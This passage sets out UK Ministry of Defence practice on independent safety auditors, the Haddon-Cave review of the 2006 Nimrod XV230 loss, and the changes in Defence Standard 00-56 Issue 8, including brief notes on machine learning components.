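### Who appoints the auditor

In 1991, when the MOD still had Crown immunity, Froome and his colleagues expected the contractor to appoint the auditor. After the MOD lost that immunity, its policy began to require or recommend that the duty holder obtain an auditor's opinion. By 2005 the MOD project team usually hired the auditor, though the contractor sometimes did.

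Clause 14.5 of Issue 4 (2007) allowed either the duty holder or the contractor to employ the auditor, but left the decision to appoint one solely to the MOD. If the contract did not specify the employer, the duty holder employed the auditor. In that case, the contractor had to give the auditor access to any premises and records that the duty holder thought necessary, including those of subcontractors. The contractor could reject a candidate who had ties to a direct competitor or whose appointment would harm its commercial interests. It could also insist on a confidentiality agreement unless the auditor was a government employee. If the contractor employed the auditor, the duty holder could reject any candidate without giving a reason.

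Under Issue 8 (2023), the Ministry of Defence (MOD) alone appoints the independent auditor, and the audit clauses no longer give the contractor a right to reject its choice. The contractor must give the auditor "reasonable access" to the information set, which is the design and analysis information relevant to safety. This is vaguer than the 2007 clause, under which the duty holder decided what access was necessary. If something unavoidable blocks access, such as another country's export controls, the contractor must tell the MOD as early as possible. The clauses mention non-disclosure agreements as a common solution to access problems.

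Issue 8 also requires the contractor to appoint a separate contractor safety auditor, who must be independent of the parts of the business they audit. Contractors already had to audit themselves under Issue 4, but the new title makes the division of work clearer. The contractor's auditor checks that the company has carried out its safety management plan. The independent auditor can then consider whether the plan was any good.

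The standard does not require every project to have an independent auditor. In 2011 the MOD's rules for ships required one unless the project was simple or low-risk, while the rules for land equipment only recommended one for projects with significant risk or complexity. If a project team decided against an auditor, DE&S expected it to record and justify the decision. ASEMS's *Independent Assurance* (2023), a clause in the MOD's safety policy for buying equipment, calls for independent review in proportion to the risk.

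### Paying for unwelcome opinions

Auditors usually have to criticise the work of the organisation that hires them. Froome describes two resulting problems. Auditors may hold back criticism if they think the project resents them, and a project may keep a poor auditor because dismissal would look like interference. He suggests judging auditors by how much of the safety argument they have covered, which a project can measure whether or not it likes the findings.

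The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) says that the contract should not make payment depend on the client accepting the auditor's conclusions, or penalise the auditor for taking a concern to senior management. DE&S adds that lack of money is a poor reason to restrict an audit, because correcting what a weak audit misses costs far more than the restriction saves. It supports this claim only by appealing to experience in general terms.

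These rules cannot guarantee an auditor the next contract. In *Challenges for MoD ISAs*, David (2012) raises the concern that whoever pays the auditor can influence its judgement, and cites the Nimrod inquiry's finding that QinetiQ, the firm in the independent role, was anxious not to lose business. David also reports that the MOD had ended contracts with auditors it did not find challenging enough, but this pressure helps only where the customer wants hard questions. Under Issue 8, the MOD appoints the auditor, who therefore no longer depends on the contractor but still depends on the MOD, whose own project team is also under examination.

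### No power of veto

Unlike a statutory regulator, the auditor cannot stop an unsafe activity, even though Froome and Bloomfield had partly modelled the role on regulation. The MOD project team keeps full responsibility for safety and may overrule the auditor.

There is a reasonable argument for not letting auditors block a project. If they could, the duty holder might treat their approval as a substitute for personal judgement, and nobody would be clearly responsible. The disadvantage is that a correct warning has no effect unless someone in authority acts on it.

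DE&S therefore expects a project that overrules its auditor to record a robust justification. Auditors have the right and the duty to raise significant concerns, even about matters outside their contract, and should take unresolved ones to the relevant safety authorities. The code of practice requires them to make their "best endeavours" to inform the people responsible for the system's safety. If the project and the auditor can't agree, the project can seek informal advice from the MOD safety office for the relevant part of the armed forces, but the project team still decides. These measures make it harder to ignore a warning quietly and leave a record that investigators could use after an accident.

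### Finding someone qualified

An auditor needs to understand safety analysis, the technology and its military use, and be able to hold an unpopular position without becoming confrontational. In 2005 Froome knew of only one British scheme in which an outside body certified auditors, and very few people had registered. Projects mostly had to judge candidates on the evidence they supplied about themselves, and a project team that lacks safety expertise may not recognise a weak auditor. The 2015 procurement guidance asks that the people who judge competence be competent to do so, but this does little to help a team without that expertise.

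By 2011 the MOD had a list of organisations it had assessed as competent to act as auditors. DE&S preferred teams to individual auditors because team members can check each other's work and bring in specialists on subjects such as software. It wanted projects to name the team leader, and preferably every member, so that a firm could not win the work by offering its experts and then send other people.

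Commercial rivalry reduces the choice of auditors further. The engineers who know most about a new missile may work for a company that makes a competing one. Froome accepts that the contractor can refuse them, because an auditor bound by a non-disclosure agreement may still accidentally reveal what they have learned. He proposes finding someone acceptable to both sides from an organisation that does not compete with the contractor. He concedes that someone with the right experience may be harder to find there, so a project may have to accept an auditor who knows less about the technology but is allowed to see the evidence.

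The code of practice has not changed since March 2012, when the working group revised it after checking it against the Nimrod inquiry's report. Issue 8 of 00-56 cites it as good practice on independence for the contractor's own auditor. The group was reviewing its documents in July 2023, according to the Safety and Reliability Society's *Independent Safety Assurance Working Group (ISA WG) Report* (2023). The code still calls the role "assessor", the word the committee removed from the 1991 standard.

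## What changed after the loss of Nimrod XV230?

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, to a mid-air fire over Afghanistan. All 14 service personnel on board died. The Nimrod was a derivative of the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been in service since October 1969. The presence of enemy forces cut short work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's board of inquiry relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. The board concluded that fuel had most probably escaped into a compartment that should have been dry, where a hot-air duct ignited it.

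Des Browne, then defence secretary, told MPs that the board had found failings for which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) must take responsibility, and apologised. In December 2007 he appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to examine the wider causes. The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary.

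Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack to the same system in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, with a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source. If the fuel came from an overflow, the first two decisions supplied the heat and the third supplied the fuel. An engineer who reviewed any one of them alone could have missed the danger of the combination, which a safety case for the whole aircraft was supposed to catch.

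### How the safety case failed

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft and other platforms. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already started in April 2001. It took until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

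Issue 2 of 00-56, from 1996, probably applied to the Nimrod safety case, because BAE Systems held its handover meetings in 2004 and the goal-based Issue 3 came out only that December. The safety case is therefore weak evidence for or against goal-based standards.

Haddon-Cave's central finding was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but, as with the army truck's service records, only to the extent that future use resembles past use. The Nimrod had gained its refuelling equipment about halfway through that period, and its parts were ageing.

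BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of them was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave found that the company had rushed the work and made errors of fact, analysis and risk classification. He also found that the company gave the impression at the handover meetings that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

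The MOD project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the work without enough supervision. It did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, follow its own safety management plan or properly appoint an independent safety adviser. It also involved too few of the people who operated the aircraft. After accepting the work, the team classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

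QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. QinetiQ's fear of losing business, described earlier, may help explain this, but the failure was basic, because discovering that most of the hazards were unresolved did not require a new fire analysis.

The analysts had identified hazard H73, which is often the hard part, but they did not assess it properly. The project team then accepted it on what Haddon-Cave called an unrealistic basis.

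In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was especially useful counter-evidence because it was a real failure in the system that H73 concerned, and there was still time to correct the mistake.

### Pressure on the project team

Much of the review deals with the MOD as an organisation. Its thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes years of reorganisation after the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. Over the same period the MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and removed a senior tier from the chain of people responsible for airworthiness, and full airworthiness audits lapsed. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that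 by 2004 controlling the budget had replaced airworthiness as the route to promotion.

In July 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned the MOD of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The RAF had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but its replacement was late, so an old fleet had to keep flying while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased its workload.

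George Baber, who led the project team, told the review that he had at times experienced a "lack of supervision" from his superiors and felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed the tier above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained Baber's failures, but not that they excused them. The explanation is plausible for the project team, which had to deliver the savings. It accounts less well for the conduct of BAE Systems and QinetiQ, which were outside the MOD's chain of command.

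*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, a company statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, admits failings in how the company applied its own procedures to the Nimrod work between 2001 and 2004. The company accepts full responsibility for them and apologises. The dates fit BAE Systems' two phases of work. The statement does not address the review's more serious finding, that the company deliberately withheld the number of open hazards. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned page by critics of the review, disputes its account of when the failings began and partly defends the team leader.

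Haddon-Cave rejected some criticism of the MOD. The coroner at the inquest had spoken of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave called the remark unjustified and thought the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP. He attributed the problems to structure, culture and procedure, and did not think people in the MOD had been indifferent to safety.

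### Was the method at fault?

Haddon-Cave blamed poor use of the safety case method more than the method itself. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The claim that it would have identified the risks is well supported, because hazard H73 was already on the list and needed only a competent assessment. Preventing the loss would also have required the MOD to act on that assessment by modifying the aircraft or restricting its use. The MOD would likely have done so for a risk of losing the whole crew, though this is less certain because it was so occupied with savings.

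Haddon-Cave's criticism went beyond the Nimrod. In his review, he called the MOD's safety case regime as a whole "ineffective and wasteful". In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) spoke of a culture of "paper safety". His complaints included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from operators and audits that covered only process. The complaint about audits supports Froome's argument that an auditor has to assess the evidence as well as check procedures.

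He also complained that safety cases had become "archaeological". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the work consisted of locating old design data and other historical documents, with little fresh analysis or challenge. This complaint comes closer to a weakness in the method itself, because a safety case has to argue that a system is safe, and people who already believe that can easily collect documents that agree with them. Those documents may all be accurate and still leave out an important hazard.

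### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but change how it used them. He recommended bringing the work back in-house and calling the result a "risk case", so that its writers would start by looking for risks instead of assuming safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, which form the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

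"Home-grown" is the most demanding of these. A project team that writes its own risk case has to think about the hazards, and it can draw on what the people who fly and maintain the aircraft know. The team also needs engineers who can do the analysis, and the cuts had weakened the MOD's engineering skills. The MOD therefore had to rebuild some of its own expertise before it could rely less on contractors, though the manufacturer still knows most about the design.

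Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth gave the government's response on 16 December 2009. Haddon-Cave welcomed the acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations in a statement that day (*Nimrod Review*, 2009). The government's plan included a new approach to safety cases, a new structure of duty holders, a joint military air accident investigation branch and a chief engineer to support each authority that operated aircraft. Ainsworth also addressed the MOD's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

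Air Marshal Kevin Leeson, the MOD's Chief of Materiel (Air), said in a statement carried by aviationnews.eu that some of the proposed improvements matched changes the MOD had made immediately after the crash.

The MOD did not adopt the new name. Its safety policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), as updated in September 2026, still refers to "safety cases". The name probably matters less than the other recommendations, since a project team can assume a system is safe whatever the document is called, but changing it would have been the simplest reminder of what had gone wrong.

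### New regulators

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the independent body Haddon-Cave had called for, began work in April 2010. Twenty years after the accident, DE&S ranks the MAA's creation among the most significant results of the review. Aviation projects now answer to a permanent body outside the project team, whereas an independent safety auditor works project by project and can only persuade.

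In 2015 the MOD created the Defence Safety Authority, which brought the MAA together with the regulators for other areas of defence. The MOD describes it as an independent regulator and investigator, set up under a charter from the defence secretary. The authority is separate from the project teams and military commanders it regulates, but its independence is limited because the defence secretary also runs the department.

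The MAA also narrowed what counts as a safety case. In military aviation, the term now covers only the air system safety case. The documents that support it, including those a contractor writes about the equipment, are called safety assessments. If a contract under 00-56 asks for a safety case report on a new radar, for example, that report counts as a safety assessment report under the aviation rules.

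The change of vocabulary has a practical purpose. The MAA's manual on these safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, makes the operator, who understands how the system is used, responsible for identifying and managing risks. A manufacturer can analyse a duct and a refuelling system but may not know how crews refuel on operations, how often maintainers find leaks or which repairs they have postponed. Under the present rules, the manufacturer's safety assessment could not settle whether a fleet was safe to fly, because it would be only one part of the operator's argument, and the operator would still have to read it.

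### 00-56 from Issue 5 to Issue 8

The MOD published Issues 5, 6 and 7 of 00-56 in 2014, 2015 and 2017, and Issue 8 on 14 October 2023. A standards catalogue lists Issue 8 as current.

In Issue 8 the Ministry of Defence changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall", which turned recommendations into requirements. Previously, a bidder could leave out a recommended task and offer a lower price. The reason given in the revision note is to avoid commercial ambiguity, and the note does not mention the Nimrod. "Should" was also ambiguous because in the MAA's rules it means that people may propose another way of meeting the requirement.

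The change makes the standard stricter, but its requirements can still vary by project. The MOD can remove clauses that do not apply, such as those on design when it is only buying a service. Each bidder must submit a matrix that shows which clauses it will meet and justifies any exceptions. As in 2007, dropping a requirement must not harm safety or weaken the evidence for it.

The contract must also define how far the contractor's analysis extends. A "reduced" analysis covers only certain parts or aspects, such as maintenance. A "full" analysis covers everything the contractor supplies and its connections to other equipment, and an "enhanced" analysis goes further. This scope matters for hazards that arise between systems. If one firm supplies an aircraft's refuelling equipment and another supplies its hot-air ducts, someone has to be responsible for working out what happens if fuel reaches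 a duct.

The contractor's information set, which the independent auditor may consult, must be complete enough for others to review and repeat all the safety-related work. The contractor must also keep it up to date and readable as software and file formats change. Keeping it usable for decades costs money, even if the term is, as the MOD says, only a label for material that contractors would produce anyway. Issue 8 tells contractors to consult the MOD where the cost becomes very high. A well-kept information set would spare later engineers much of the searching through old records that Haddon-Cave criticised.

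The safety case is the part of the information set that contains the argument and its supporting evidence. Contractors may not have to deliver either of them in full. Instead they write summaries for different readers:

| Document | Main readers |
|---|---|
| Safety case report | The MOD officials responsible for safety while the MOD is buying the system |
| Information set safety summary | The people who connect the system to other equipment, and those who operate it |
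| Command summary | The people responsible for safety once the system is in service |

Only these accountable people may decide that a risk is ALARP and tolerable, so the command summary has to give them what they need for that decision, even if they did not follow the design. A commander sending the army trucks from the earlier example into the mountains needs to know about any limit on the brakes when they are hot, and has less use for the failure analysis of the pedal sensor. But a summary can leave out problems that are clear in the full documents. A summary of the Nimrod safety case would have needed to show the proportion of open hazards on its first page.

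Issue 8 also requires the contractor to look for counter-evidence, which the MOD had only advised in 2007. The duty is meant to stop engineers from assuming that a system is "safe anyway" because it has a good record. It is hard to enforce, because an auditor can more easily confirm that engineers searched for counter-evidence than that they wanted to find it.

Defence Standard 00-56 can do little about several of the failures on the Nimrod. It binds contractors, so it would have applied to BAE Systems but not to the MOD project team. The MOD also says it does not intend the standard for contracts with independent safety auditors, so it would not cover work like QinetiQ's. Issue 8 requires contractors to have a safety management system but places no requirements on safety culture, because a contract cannot enforce one. A new safety culture was one of Haddon-Cave's eight main areas of recommendation,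 and it depends on the MOD's own policies, its regulators and the people in charge.

Part 1 of the standard has also grown, from 18 pages in 2007 to 44 in Issue 8, partly because it now includes explanatory notes. A longer standard need not lead to longer safety cases, but Issue 8 requires eight types of safety document, including the hazard log report and the command summary, which is hard to reconcile with Haddon-Cave's call for fewer documents.

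### Machine learning

Some of the notes in Issue 8 concern machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. With machine learning, engineers may not be able to trace a safety requirement to specific lines of code, as they can in conventional software. Both the York method and the reissued 00-55 rely on tracing each requirement into the detailed design, so a contractor has to find another way to show that the requirement is met.

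The information set also becomes harder to maintain. To repeat an analysis of a machine-learning component, an engineer may need the exact version of the software and the data used to train it, and both may change often. The MOD warns that large, fast-changing datasets will be particularly challenging, and tells contractors to plan for them early.

According to the notes, suitable standards and training may not exist yet for new technology in general. A contractor may draw on emerging practice from another field, such as the car industry, use staff with experience of related technologies, and bring in outside advice. The competence requirements still apply in full, so the contractor has to persuade the MOD that these people are qualified to judge a system that few engineers have assessed.
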